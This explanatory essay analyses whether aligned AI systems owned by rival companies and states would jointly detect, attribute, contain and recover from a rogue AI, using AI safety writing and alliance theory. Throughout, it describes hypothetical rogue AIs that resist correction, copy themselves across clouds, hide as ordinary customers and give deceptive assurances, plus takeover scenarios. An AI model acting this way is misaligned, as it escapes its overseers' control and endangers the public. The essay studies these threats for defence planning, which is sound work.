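# Would aligned AI systems serving rival firms and states act together against a rogue AI?

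## The question and the assumptions behind it

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of everyone entitled to control it and that resists or escapes correction. This definition excludes a system that misbehaves but stops when its operators tell it to, and one that attacks a power grid because its owner ordered it to. Most research on AI safety aims to keep rogue systems from arising. A smaller body of writing covers what would happen if one arose anyway, in a world where developers had already built other AI systems of similar ability that behave as their operators wish.

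One hopeful answer, the incumbency claim, is that aligned systems would defeat a rogue AI because they would have arrived first, and they and their owners would hold most of the world's computing power, infrastructure and money. The rogue would have to earn or steal its resources against capable opponents. An incumbent is an aligned AI system already established when the rogue appears, together with its principal, the person, firm or state on whose behalf the system acts.

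Arguments that aligned AI systems could stop a rogue AI usually add up the aligned systems' resources as though one defender controlled them all. But these systems would serve companies that compete for the same customers and governments that arm against one another. Even if their combined resources were ample, they might count for little if each system faced the rogue alone.

### What an aligned system is aligned with

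The answer depends heavily on what "aligned" means. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano, a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021), calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This narrow sense is called intent alignment, and it doesn't require the operator's aims to be good. Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries hard to do what the boss wants but may still misjudge what that is.

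A broader aim is to give AI systems good values, so that they care about human welfare whoever employs them. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, argues against making this the main target. He wants AI to comply with a written specification, sensibly interpreted, and to fall back on moral principles only where the specification has gaps. He accepts that such an AI would never act like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile alarm to be false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. Barak thinks humans may sometimes break rules for the greater good, but that AI systems should not be allowed to.

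The difference matters greatly for joint defence. An AI with good values in general might alert a competitor's engineers on its own initiative if it found a rogue AI. A perfectly intent-aligned AI would tell its principal, and would tell no one else if the principal preferred silence. So even if intent alignment succeeds, firms and states still decide whether incumbents cooperate, and the systems may have picked up suspicion of rivals from them.

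Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), expects the earliest highly capable AI systems to follow orders. He argues that the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of humanity's. Instruction-following AI also looks easier to build, which gives them a respectable excuse for choosing it. If he is right, the case to plan for is one in which the incumbent AI systems are intent-aligned.

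### The claim and its single defender

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives the most abstract version of the claim. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and the other 99 per cent is divided among 99 groups of humans, each with 1 per cent and aligned AI of equal quality. If every strategy that gains influence for the unaligned AI has a counterpart that a group can use, then by symmetry each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, and humanity should keep about 99 per cent.

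In this version, the groups do not have to cooperate; each only has to keep pace with the rogue. But this works for a contest over shares of a fixed total, and a rogue that can destroy what it cannot win is no longer in that kind of contest. The rogue may also hide, and the groups gain nothing by hiding too. They need to find and overwhelm it, but the traces they need may be scattered across all 99 groups.

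Christiano put the point less formally in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had argued that survival requires a "pivotal act", a decisive step, taken with the help of an aligned AI, that prevents anyone from releasing a lethal one. Christiano thinks the search for such an act is misguided, because aligned systems can lower the danger gradually. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly and use up the "free energy", such as unpatched software, idle servers and easy ways to make money, that a rogue AI would otherwise use to grow explosively. But Christiano is pessimistic about coordination in the same post. He notes that geopolitical agreement has often failed even when the stakes were unambiguous, and that the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to a novel challenge,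 which was already only 50-50 in 2019.

Barak argues that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its relative power. North Korea might have ruled the world if it had been sent back 200 years with its present arsenal, but today it is a poor pariah state. He measures intelligence roughly in units of compute, and divides the uses of compute into attack, defence and neutral profit-making. As long as defence dominates attack, the present order should hold. Advanced AI multiplies what attackers can do with a given budget, but it also multiplies the defenders' budget, and Barak expects the cost of very large attacks to rise faster than their size.

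Barak expects many developers in many countries, but adding up their compute as "defender compute" treats them as a single defender. The sum measures their strength only if its parts can work on the same problem. In an invented example, a rogue AI holds 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and nineteen incumbents hold 5 per cent each. Together the incumbents have nineteen times the rogue's compute, but each alone only equals it. If each incumbent devotes a tenth of its compute to defence while the rogue uses all of its own for attack, the pooled advantage shrinks to 1.9 to one, and a lone incumbent is outmatched ten to one. Incumbents could shift more compute to defence in an emergency if they learned of it in time. Replying to a critic, Barak compared the domination he has in mind to that of the United States over North Korea, which is a much larger advantage than 1.9 to one.

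The same assumption runs through discussions of what strategists call the deployment problem. A developer that moves too fast may release a dangerous system, but moving too slowly may let a less careful developer take the lead. The usual hope is that careful developers will collectively stay strong enough to contain careless ones, which depends heavily on the careful developers acting together.

Defenders are also weaker when they work separately, for a technical reason. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on work by Garfinkel and Dafoe about how the balance between attack and defence changes with investment. Suppose an attacker and a defender each look for flaws in the defender's software and each find one. They have probably found different flaws, so the attack succeeds. The defender gains the advantage only by investing enough to find nearly all the flaws. Nineteen incumbents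 who separately search the same widely used software will find many of the same flaws. Each may find too few to overcome the attackers' advantage, even though their pooled findings would have been enough to protect them all.

### How much a head start is worth

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also offer a way to put time into the argument. Their model has three main quantities: the time an attacker needs to prepare and carry out an attack (AT), the time a defender needs to prepare a defence (DT), and the lag between the attacker's start and the defender's (LT). In their basic case the dangerous system comes first and strikes every potential rival as soon as it can. It wins if

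AT < LT + DT.

The head start therefore favours the attacker. Using the paper's illustrative probabilities, a reader who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, would put the chance that a single system ends up dominant at 92 per cent or more.

The incumbency claim reverses the order of arrival. If the defenders start first and the rogue starts LT later, the defence is ready in time when

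DT < LT + AT,

and the head start now works for the defenders. This is the incumbency claim in one line, and it shows two places where division hurts. With several defenders, the DT that matters may be the slowest one's, because a rogue that overruns one weak incumbent acquires that incumbent's resources. And a lead helps only against attacks that somebody foresaw. Against a new method, preparation begins when the first victim recognises it, and for everyone else it begins when the warning arrives. If no warning arrives, each incumbent starts from zero.

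Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider the broader question of whether one dominant AI or many would be safer, and tentatively favour many. They argue that if one AI in ten turns out aligned, a single dominant AI has only a one-in-ten chance of being aligned, whereas a large number of AIs would include some advocates for humanity. Humans might also join a coalition, as small states do. They favour many only conditionally, because persistent conflict among the AI systems could harm humans as war harms civilians.

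### Objections from a world of many principals

Herd's essay is the most direct challenge to the optimistic view. He grants that alignment succeeds and asks what happens when many people own AI systems that obey orders and can improve themselves. He argues that someone will eventually tell such a system to hide, build up its abilities and take over. Because whoever strikes first probably wins, he likens the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and a single round. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the others whatever they do, although all would be better off if nobody did. With a single round, nobody can punish a betrayal later.

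The attacker Herd fears is a human with an obedient AI, so his scenario contains no rogue AI in the strict sense. It matters here because incumbents would still fear such attackers when a rogue AI did appear. An incumbent that opens its logs to a rival, or commits its defences to rescuing the rival, has to consider what the rival's owner will do afterwards.

Herd sees some hope. A handful of AI systems whose owners share similar values might act together to stop further proliferation, and a coalition of "loosely cooperative" systems might monitor all the others. He points to nuclear deterrence, which the world has so far survived with nine armed states. After discussion with readers, he concluded that a world with a few government-controlled systems could last for a while but not indefinitely, unless the systems devised forms of coordination that no human has yet proposed.

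Herd also summarises a more pessimistic argument by Steve Byrnes, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, which does concern rogues. Byrnes describes an all-out attack by a misaligned system before societies have hardened their networks, with a full nuclear exchange as the central danger. Herd thinks this is less likely because he expects instruction-following to mostly work. If Byrnes is right, though, incumbents would have very little time to start cooperating, and any arrangements they had not already made would probably come too late.

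Other critics doubt that even united defenders would be strong enough. One reader of Barak's essay objected that advanced AI might compress a century of technical progress into five years, producing many lethal inventions, and that aligned systems would have to cope with all of them. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an analysis of whether intent-aligned AI could hold off a system capable of takeover, makes a similar point with its "single domain theorem", which holds that if victory in one domain, such as biological weapons, is enough for takeover, strong defences everywhere else do not help. These objections are serious, but they concern the strength of the defence, so they would still apply if the defenders united, and disunity would make the problem worse.

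### Five tasks and what each needs from a rival

Joint defence means cooperation among incumbents in detecting the rogue, attributing it, warning others, containing it or recovering afterwards. In a hypothetical case, a self-copying AI is running on servers in three countries, A, B and C, inside the clouds of two competing companies, Alder and Birch. Alder has data centres in A and B, and Birch has data centres in B and C. The governments of A and C distrust each other. Both companies and all three governments have their own intent-aligned AI systems.

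Detection comes first, and it requires data. Alder's system notices some odd accounts that rent small amounts of computing power and pay on time. On their own, these look like ordinary start-ups. Only a comparison with Birch's records would show the same pattern of payments and traffic there. Barak favours detection over prevention partly because an attacker has to escape notice every time, while a defender needs to notice only once. Divided records weaken that advantage, since the rogue only has to look unremarkable to each company separately. Alder therefore needs customer data from Birch, or at least honest answers to narrow questions about it.

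Attribution means working out which system is behind an attack, and whose it is. If the copies descend from a model that Birch trained, Birch can probably establish this faster than anyone else by comparing them with its own private files. But to share that finding, Birch would have to make the embarrassing admission that it lost control of its product. Government officials in A also need to know whether they face a rogue AI or an operation by C, and a denial from C will not reassure them much.

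Sending a warning takes little bandwidth, but it reveals what the sender can see and perhaps that it has suffered a breach. The receiver also has to believe the warning enough to act on it. Birch would have reason to doubt a warning that called for shutting down profitable servers, because a dishonest competitor would send the same one.

Containing the rogue AI is the most demanding task because the companies must act at the same time. If Alder removes every copy from its machines on Monday but Birch waits until Wednesday, the copies on Birch's machines can spread back to Alder's on Tuesday. Each company needs the other to cut off paying customers at an agreed hour, even though some of those customers are surely innocent. The authorities in three countries must also permit this, or at least not forbid it.

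Recovery is slower. The companies restore systems from clean backups, replace stolen passwords and keys, and search for surviving copies of the rogue AI. Alder may need spare capacity from Birch while its own servers are down, when Birch could take Alder's customers instead. Alder also needs Birch to report truthfully whether its cloud is clean, because a single surviving copy can spread again.

### Three ways for cooperation to fail

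Suppose Alder finds the rogue and tells nobody. Alder may not want to cooperate. Perhaps most of the rogue's copies are in Birch's data centres, and Alder cares more about its position relative to Birch than about its own modest losses. Or perhaps it expects others to deal with the rogue. Alder's AI will not correct this, since it is trying to do what Alder wants.

Alder might instead be willing to cooperate but afraid to. Both companies would gain from a simultaneous shutdown, but each suspects that the other will delay, or keep the logs and study them for commercial secrets. Suspicion is worse between governments, because a request to inspect data centres for a rogue AI is also a good pretext for espionage. Some way to check the other side's conduct or penalise broken promises would help.

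The last possibility is that Alder and Birch trust each other and still cannot act. Alder's engineers may not know whom to call at Birch outside working hours, or its lawyers may forbid them to share customer records. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* attributes the legal constraints to intent alignment itself, because defensive AI answers to people and organisations that have to obey the law, whereas a rogue can break into servers and spend stolen money. The paper notes that a private security company has few rights beyond its clients' own servers, and that a police force can act only within its territory and only after somebody has broken a law. Armies and secret services can reach further but risk escalation. Defenders have permission to stop a runaway system if its owner agrees, but may have none if the owner denies that it is dangerous. Obeying the law also has benefits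 for defenders, including public credibility and help from the authorities. Looser rules for defensive AI would widen their options, but the paper warns that such rules could also endanger citizens.

All three failures look the same from outside, because in each case the companies don't communicate, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. A hotline between Alder and Birch achieves nothing if Alder would rather see Birch suffer. Legal permission to share records does not make either company believe what the other sends. But if the companies start sharing information soon after the law changes, they were probably willing all along and the law was holding them back.

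## Theories of when rival powers unite against a common threat

The most developed theories of when rivals cooperate against a shared danger come from international relations, the study of how states deal with one another. The main theories start from anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their agreements. Anarchy describes the governments of A and C better than the companies Alder and Birch, which can take each other to court. But much of the reasoning also applies to companies, because it requires only two parties that worry about each other's strength.

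### Allying against the most dangerous actor

According to the older balance-of-power theory, states join forces against the strongest state or coalition. Stephen Walt revised this view in a 1985 article and his 1987 book *The Origins of Alliances*. His balance-of-threat theory holds that states ally against the actor that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest one. The level of threat depends on an actor's total power, geographic proximity and offensive capability, and on how aggressive its intentions appear, according to the summary in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994). Walt called allying against the threat "balancing", and concluded from a large survey of alliances in the Middle East and Southwest Asia that it is far more common than siding with the threat.

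The same four factors apply to a rogue AI, but most of them are harder to judge than they are for a state. Outsiders can roughly estimate a state's total power from its population, industry and armed forces. A rogue AI's power would come from its computing capacity, its money and the people it had hired or deceived, and it would have good reason to hide all of them. Alder can count only the unusual accounts on its own servers, so it will probably underestimate the rogue AI's power.

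Distance normally protects states. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) cites the economist Kenneth Boulding's rule that a nation can use less of its strength the further from home it operates. Software does not weaken with distance. Proximity to a rogue AI means running the same programs as it does, renting from the same cloud companies or having a network connection to an infected machine. An incumbent can at least list its own connections, which makes proximity the easiest factor to judge. Proximity also varies a good deal. For example, a ministry that runs its AI on an isolated network is further from the rogue than a company that sells access online, and should feel less pressure to join an alliance.

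Incumbents could partly estimate a rogue AI's offensive capability. If the rogue descends from a known model, that model's developer has probably tested how well it can break into computers or assist with weapons. Other incumbents would have to trust the developer's account of the results, and a rogue that had improved itself since the tests would be more capable than they showed.

A rogue AI's intentions are the hardest part of the threat to judge. States judge one another by speeches, treaties and past conduct, but a rogue AI may have no past conduct to study, and while it is weak it would probably do best to look like an ordinary customer. Once incumbents discover that it resists correction, they know it will fight to survive, but not whether it wants to take over or only to avoid deletion. It can also give each of them different assurances.

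Walt's theory predicts that states ally against whatever seems most threatening, so C would join A against the rogue only if the rogue looked more dangerous than A. Officials in C see that A has missiles, a large AI industry and a long record of hostility, while all they see of the rogue is some suspicious server accounts. If they followed the theory exactly, they would continue to balance against A until the rogue had displayed its power, and by then containing it would be much harder.

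An argument about the 1930s suggests how long such a change can take. Robert Kaufman objected that the democracies' slow response to Hitler contradicts Walt's theory, since Hitler had given ample warning. Walt answered that Hitler's intentions had been ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939, and Schweller finds this answer convincing. But if ambiguous intentions delayed an alliance against a large and visible army, they could easily delay one against a program that hides. *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, a book on responses to rising powers, emphasizes that the value of delay influences whether states balance. Waiting can be sensible when it brings better information about a slowly rising state, but it is much riskier against an AI that copies itself, which could spread in the meantime.

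Schweller notes that every state in the two regions Walt surveyed faced an external threat throughout the period. The survey is therefore evidence of what states do once they know they are in danger, but it offers little guidance on how quickly rivals would agree that a new kind of danger exists.

### Siding with the threat

States sometimes join the dangerous side, which Walt called bandwagoning. He argued that a state may do this to divert an attack onto somebody else or to get a share of the spoils when the stronger side wins. He expected bandwagoning mainly from weak states, from states that lack credible allies, and near the end of a war whose outcome is already clear.

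Both motives could lead companies to help a rogue AI. A small cloud company might leave the rogue's accounts running in return for a promise not to attack its systems. A developer that had fallen behind might accept stolen research from it. Some companies would help unknowingly, by renting servers to the rogue without knowing who the customer was.

Schweller argues that Walt's definition of bandwagoning, which covers only states responding to threats, misses many that join a stronger side because they see an opportunity. In his account, these states are often dissatisfied with their place in the existing order, and they move away from declining powers and towards rising ones. By this reasoning, the incumbents most likely to make a deal with a rogue AI would be pariah governments and companies that are losing the commercial race. Even a large and united coalition would have to worry about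 them, because the rogue AI needs only one willing host.

Leaders may also fear enemies at home more than foreign ones. Steven David's idea of "omnibalancing", which Schweller reviews, is that governments with a weak grip on power may appease a foreign adversary to deal with a more dangerous domestic one. A ruler who feared a coup might tolerate a rogue AI that offered to watch his generals.

There are good reasons to refuse such offers. McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, calls bandwagoning a particularly poor option for states able to fight, and Walt stressed that the weaker partner accepts a subordinate role. A rogue AI would be an even less reliable patron than a great power, since its partners couldn't hold it to a promise once it no longer needed them. The leading AI developers and the governments behind them are strong enough to resist, so bandwagoning is mostly a danger among a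 coalition's weaker members. The stronger members have a harder problem in tolerating one another's gains.

### When the rival would gain more

Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) replied to neoliberal institutionalism, which held that international institutions help states to cooperate by making their dealings regular and by arranging punishment for cheats. Grieco accepted that institutions might protect states against cheating. But he argued that another obstacle remains, because a partner who keeps every promise may still gain more from the deal and become a threat later. In his view, states under anarchy therefore care about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with a rival.

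He expressed this as a formula. If V is a state's own payoff, W is its rival's payoff and k is its concern about the gap between them, the value of an outcome to that state is

U = V − k(W − V).

In Grieco's model, k measures how much a state minds its partner gaining more than it does. When k is zero, the state cares only about its own payoff. Grieco thought that k is always above zero, even between allies, but *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* accepts that states in a shared defence community worry less about a gap with an ally than about the same gap with an enemy.

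Suppose joint defence is worth 5 to Alder and 8 to Birch, and Alder's k is 2. Alder values cooperation at 5 − 2(8 − 5) = −1. Refusing is worth 0 if it leaves both companies as they were, so Alder turns down a deal that would have brought it a gain of 5.

A threat means that refusing to cooperate leads to losses. If the rogue AI would inflict the same loss D on both companies, refusal leaves no gap between them and is worth −D to Alder, so cooperation is the better choice once D exceeds 1. But suppose most of the rogue's copies are in Birch's data centres, so that Alder would lose 2 and Birch 4 if Alder refused. Alder now values refusal at −2 − 2(−4 + 2) = 2, so it refuses again, even though its own loss is twice the threshold for cooperation when both companies lose equally.

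A bigger threat would not necessarily make rivals unite. If Alder stands to lose *a* and Birch *b*, refusal is worth −*a* + k(*b* − *a*) to Alder. This is positive when *b* is more than (k + 1)/k times *a*, or 1.5 times *a* when k = 2. Multiplying both losses by a hundred raises the value of refusal from 2 to 200. How equally the rogue AI threatens the two therefore matters, as well as how large the threat is.

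Taken literally, the formula implies that Alder would accept any amount of harm as long as Birch suffered sufficiently more, and few boards or governments would go that far. Lieshout criticises Grieco for neglecting what happens to states that refuse to cooperate. He argues that a state facing certain destruction by a common enemy without an alliance will accept one even if its ally gains far more from it. A rogue AI that could destroy both companies would also threaten them with roughly equal losses, since each would lose everything. But while a rogue is still small enough to contain, its damage is likely to be local, so the incumbents are more likely to disagree about whether to act.

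In the case where Alder refuses, Birch could make the deal acceptable by compensating Alder. If Birch has the same k, it values cooperation at 14 and refusal at −8. A transfer of just over 0.6 from Birch to Alder raises the deal's value to Alder above 2, and Birch still values the deal at nearly 11. The transfer might take the form of spare computing capacity or a share of the clean-up costs. Birch would have to hand it over at once, because promising it for after the emergency creates a commitment problem, in which Alder cannot be sure that Birch will keep its promise.

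All of this depends on k, the weight a state gives to the gap between its partner's gain and its own, which nobody has measured for AI companies. A lower k makes quite lopsided deals acceptable. In Lieshout's example, a state with a k of 0.7 accepts a deal that gives it 25 and its partner 60, since 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. He expects concern about this gap to be weak where one side is far more powerful and strong between near equals, who may regard any addition to the other's strength as a threat. He also expects it to rise when states cannot form stable expectations about one another. Closely matched AI developers in a fast-moving field meet both conditions for a high k.

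### When the gap matters less

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, one of two replies to Grieco published in 1991, Robert Powell argued that states' concern with relative gains comes from their situation and need not be part of what they want. The states in his model care only about their own payoffs. When fighting would do them little harm, a state that gains more can use its advantage to attack, so its partner has to worry about the gap and cooperation collapses. When fighting would do so much harm that no state would attempt it, the gap no longer matters and the same states can cooperate.

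In Powell's argument, the size of k depends on how much an attacker would lose by fighting, which depends on the weapons available. Herd fears that whoever strikes first with an obedient AI will probably win. If he is right, an attacker would lose little by fighting, and governments have reason to watch every gain a rival makes, including gains from fighting a rogue together. If nuclear retaliation would still make a first strike ruinous, they have less reason to. Companies rarely use force against one another, but in a market where the leader takes most of the profit, a company that lets its competitor gain more may not survive as an independent business.

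Duncan Snidal replied that relative gains are a serious obstacle mainly between two states, and that the problem generally weakens as more states are involved. If only Alder and Birch exist, nothing offsets the ground Alder loses to Birch. But if a third company, Cedar, stays out of the deal and gains nothing, Alder pulls ahead of Cedar by cooperating with Birch. Suppose Alder compares its gain with the average of its rivals' gains. That average is 4, which is below Alder's own 5, so Alder now values the deal at 5 − 2(4 − 5) = 7, up from −1.

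The effect is weaker for joint defence than this suggests. If Cedar free-rides on the rogue's removal and also gains 8, the average is 8 and the value of the deal returns to −1. Adding actors should therefore help more with agreements whose benefits members can keep among themselves, such as a private exchange of threat intelligence, than with an agreement to remove the rogue, which protects everybody. A third company also doesn't help if Alder compares itself only with Birch. Governments that see AI as a contest between the United States and China may think this way, however many other countries take part.

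In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other important reasons why states care about relative gains. Snidal responded with a further proof about the number of states. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) contended that the analysis of how the number of states matters rests on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions. Snidal's result gives some reason for optimism about a world with many AI developers, but it is not settled enough to plan around.

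Theorists give conflicting advice about how large a coalition should be. Institutionalists prefer few partners, because small groups can more easily negotiate and see who breaks a promise. Grieco thought a larger group could help, because it lowers the chance that one partner will gain more than the others. Lieshout suggests that a pact in which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all would calm their fears about unequal gains. But every member must then stay ready to aid the others, which limits how far each can specialise. AI incumbents, for example, might each have to maintain their own team for tracking rogue systems, even though a single shared team would be cheaper.

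### Leaving the danger to others

An incumbent that agrees the rogue is the greatest threat, and doesn't object to its rivals' gains, may still wait for somebody else to act. Kenneth Waltz, whose work underlies most of these theories, described two opposite mistakes that states make when there are several great powers. In buck-passing, a state counts on others to stop a rising threat. In chain-ganging, states tie themselves so closely to a reckless ally that it can drag them into a war. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) tries to explain why European powers chain-ganged in 1914 and passed the buck in the 1930s.

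In one theory, whether rival powers unite against a common threat depends on how easy their leaders believe conquest to be. Leaders who expect attackers to win quickly cannot let an important ally fall, so they commit themselves in advance and fight at full strength from the start. Leaders who expect defenders to hold out stay out of the fighting, because they assume that the first victim will survive without them and that the war will exhaust the attacker, making it less dangerous to them.

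This complicates the incumbency claim, because Barak's hope rests on defence being stronger than attack, and incumbents who believe that have less reason to help one another. Each can assume that the company under attack will cope. This does little harm if defence really is stronger, but otherwise the rogue AI can defeat the incumbents one at a time. Incumbents who expect the sudden, all-out attack that Byrnes describes would have a strong motive to rescue even a careless competitor. However, a competitor that was sure of rescue might become more careless.

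Christensen and Snyder emphasise that states act on whether they believe attack or defence has the advantage, and that these beliefs were almost exactly wrong before both world wars. They think the most likely reasons are that people drew lessons from the last major war, and that militaries free of civilian control favoured attack while civilian leaders looked for excuses to stay out. Nobody has fought a war against a rogue AI, so executives and officials would probably reason from ordinary cyberattacks. Most large organisations survive those, which would incline executives and officials to pass the buck, leaving others to confront the threat.

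Waltz argued that neither mistake arises when there are only two great powers, because neither power has anyone else strong enough to pass the buck to. The United States and China are well ahead of other countries in AI, but Waltz's argument doesn't cover a rogue AI, because it assumes that the threat to each superpower is the other one. A rogue AI would be a third party, and each superpower could hope that the other would deal with it and be weakened by the effort.

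The theories so far treat each state as a single decision-maker. Schweller also studied underbalancing, in which states fail to recognise a dangerous threat, choose not to react, or react feebly. In his paper *Unanswered Threats*, he argues that the states most prone to it are fragmented ones whose leaders are constrained by domestic politics. His book of the same title traces it to four factors: whether a country's leaders agree with one another, how cohesive they are as a group, how united the society is, and how secure the government feels. A company can be similarly divided. Birch's security team may want to warn Alder tonight, while its lawyers want to wait and its sales managers dispute that the accounts are suspicious. Intent-aligned AI would not necessarily resolve this, since it needs to know what Birch wants and Birch has not decided.

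Rival powers may all respond promptly to a common threat but still act separately. Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, found that over the past two centuries great powers typically avoided alliances, but consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. McCallion, by contrast, holds that states facing a major threat tend to join forces. Both could be right if alliances are rare overall but common in moments of acute danger. Against a fast-moving rogue AI, however, those responding would start with the habits and arrangements they already had. The equivalent habit for AI companies is to harden their own networks and copy each other's defences, which is useful but loses the benefit of pooling what each company finds.

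### Applications to AI

Since 2025, several writers have applied this kind of reasoning to AI, mostly to US-China relations. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that both countries have an interest in human survival, which a superintelligent AI beyond human control might threaten. Their interests diverge over less extreme outcomes, especially relative gains and the distribution of power. This fits the arithmetic above, in which rivals agree when a threat would ruin them equally but may not when the danger is smaller and uneven. The article also recommends that Washington reassure Beijing that it does not intend to destabilise the Chinese government. Omnibalancing supports that advice, since a government that fears losing power may see foreign help against a rogue AI as more dangerous than the AI itself.

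Babic and Wong (2026) describe AI competition as a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is best for both if each trusts the other to turn up. In their account, the stag represents, in part, the prevention of dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. If they are right, mistrust is the main obstacle to cooperation, and better communication should help a great deal.

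But concern about relative gains can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that half a stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Let k be the weight each hunter gives to the gap between his own payoff and his partner's. If k is zero, a hunter who expects his partner to hunt the stag prefers to join him. If k is above zero, abandoning the partner becomes more attractive, because the hunter gets a hare while the partner gets nothing, which is worth 3 + 3k to the hunter. Once k exceeds one third, this is more than 4, and each hunter does better to chase hares whatever the other does. Trust alone is then not enough to make them cooperate. So the optimism of Babic and Wong is justified only if the two governments care fairly little about the gap between them.

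*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a much harsher approach called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. In Delaney's account of the paper's forecast, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the sabotage might begin with cyberattacks on data centres and extend to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post on the same strategy, argues that a state has reason to fear a rival's project because the rival could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to threaten everyone else's survival.

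In Walt's terms this is balancing, but the threat is the rival's project, and the states act before any rogue exists. It could prevent some rogues from arising, but once one had escaped, the same preparations would probably hinder joint defence. A government whose data centre went offline would have to consider whether a rogue had attacked it or a rival had carried out its threat. Strikes on computing infrastructure would also destroy capacity that the defenders needed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which criticises the strategy, predicts misperception even without a rogue. It argues that nobody will know when a rival's project has become dangerous, so each side will scrutinise the other with something close to paranoia.

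Other proposals would require less of the two governments, which agreed in May 2026 to begin official talks on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls for practical cooperation alongside competition. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise recommended modest goals, which it called "AI safety in parallel". Grieco's formula helps explain the appeal of parallel work: if each country makes its own systems safer, neither has to give the other anything that might widen a gap between them. Parallel work would also reduce the number of rogue AIs either country faced, but it would not provide for joint detection or containment once a rogue AI had spread through data centres in both countries.

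## Free-riding in a shared defence

A joint defence can fall short even when its members bear each other no ill will. Suppose Alder and Birch both want the rogue gone, and neither minds what the other gains. If Alder removes it, Birch is safe too, even if Birch contributed nothing. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, because nobody can be excluded from it and one party's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. Each company therefore has a reason to free-ride by leaving the other to deal with the rogue.

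### Who pays in an alliance

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, the economists Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why NATO's members kept smaller forces than they had declared necessary, and why the United States paid so much of the bill. They argued that even a member acting in good faith buys defence only until one more unit costs more than it is worth to that member. Because each member leaves out what the unit is worth to its allies, every member buys too little.

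Large members also tend to pay more than their share. Olson and Zeckhauser imagine two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose Big would buy ten units of defence on its own and Little would buy four. In an alliance, Big's ten units protect both countries. Little already has more than it would have bought, so it buys nothing, and Big still pays for all ten. The split is less extreme when the model includes the strain of heavy spending on Big's budget, but Big still pays a disproportionate share.

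NATO in 1964 fitted this pattern loosely. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Across fourteen members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. Portugal, which was fighting an independence movement in Angola, had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-largest share, 7.7 per cent. Olson and Zeckhauser note that forces a country raises for its own purposes can also strengthen the alliance.

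Since then, a member's size has become a poorer guide to how much it contributes. Kwon's *Retests on the Theory of Collective Action* (1998) found that the model had lost its predictive power by the 1970s. In 2025, Poland, Lithuania and Latvia spent the largest shares of GDP on defence, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?*. The United States still paid more than its size would suggest, with 52 per cent of the alliance's GDP and 60 per cent of its spending, as The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025* (2026) reported. The theory can accommodate the eastern members, because it bases contributions on how highly each country values defence, and a country near the enemy may value it more. In a defence against a rogue AI, the largest contributor might be the largest cloud company, or a smaller one whose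 systems the rogue had already entered.

The largest contributor to a shared defence will have little bargaining power. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that a large ally cannot credibly threaten to withdraw its contribution, because it would suffer most from the loss.

They also conclude, oddly, that suspicion among allies can help. Countries that distrust one another keep larger forces, and they can also use those forces against the common enemy, although they coordinate them less well. Alder might harden its networks mainly to keep out Birch's spies, which would also hinder a rogue AI. But suspicion helps only with measures that Alder wants for itself. It makes Alder less willing to share its logs or send a warning.

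### How separate efforts combine

The damage from free-riding depends on how individual efforts combine to provide protection. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases, in which protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the best single effort, or the weakest one. Varian applied these cases to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Scott Barrett used the same division for global problems in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gases add up wherever they happen, one country's discovery of a vaccine can serve the whole world, and a disease is extinct only when the last country has got rid of it.

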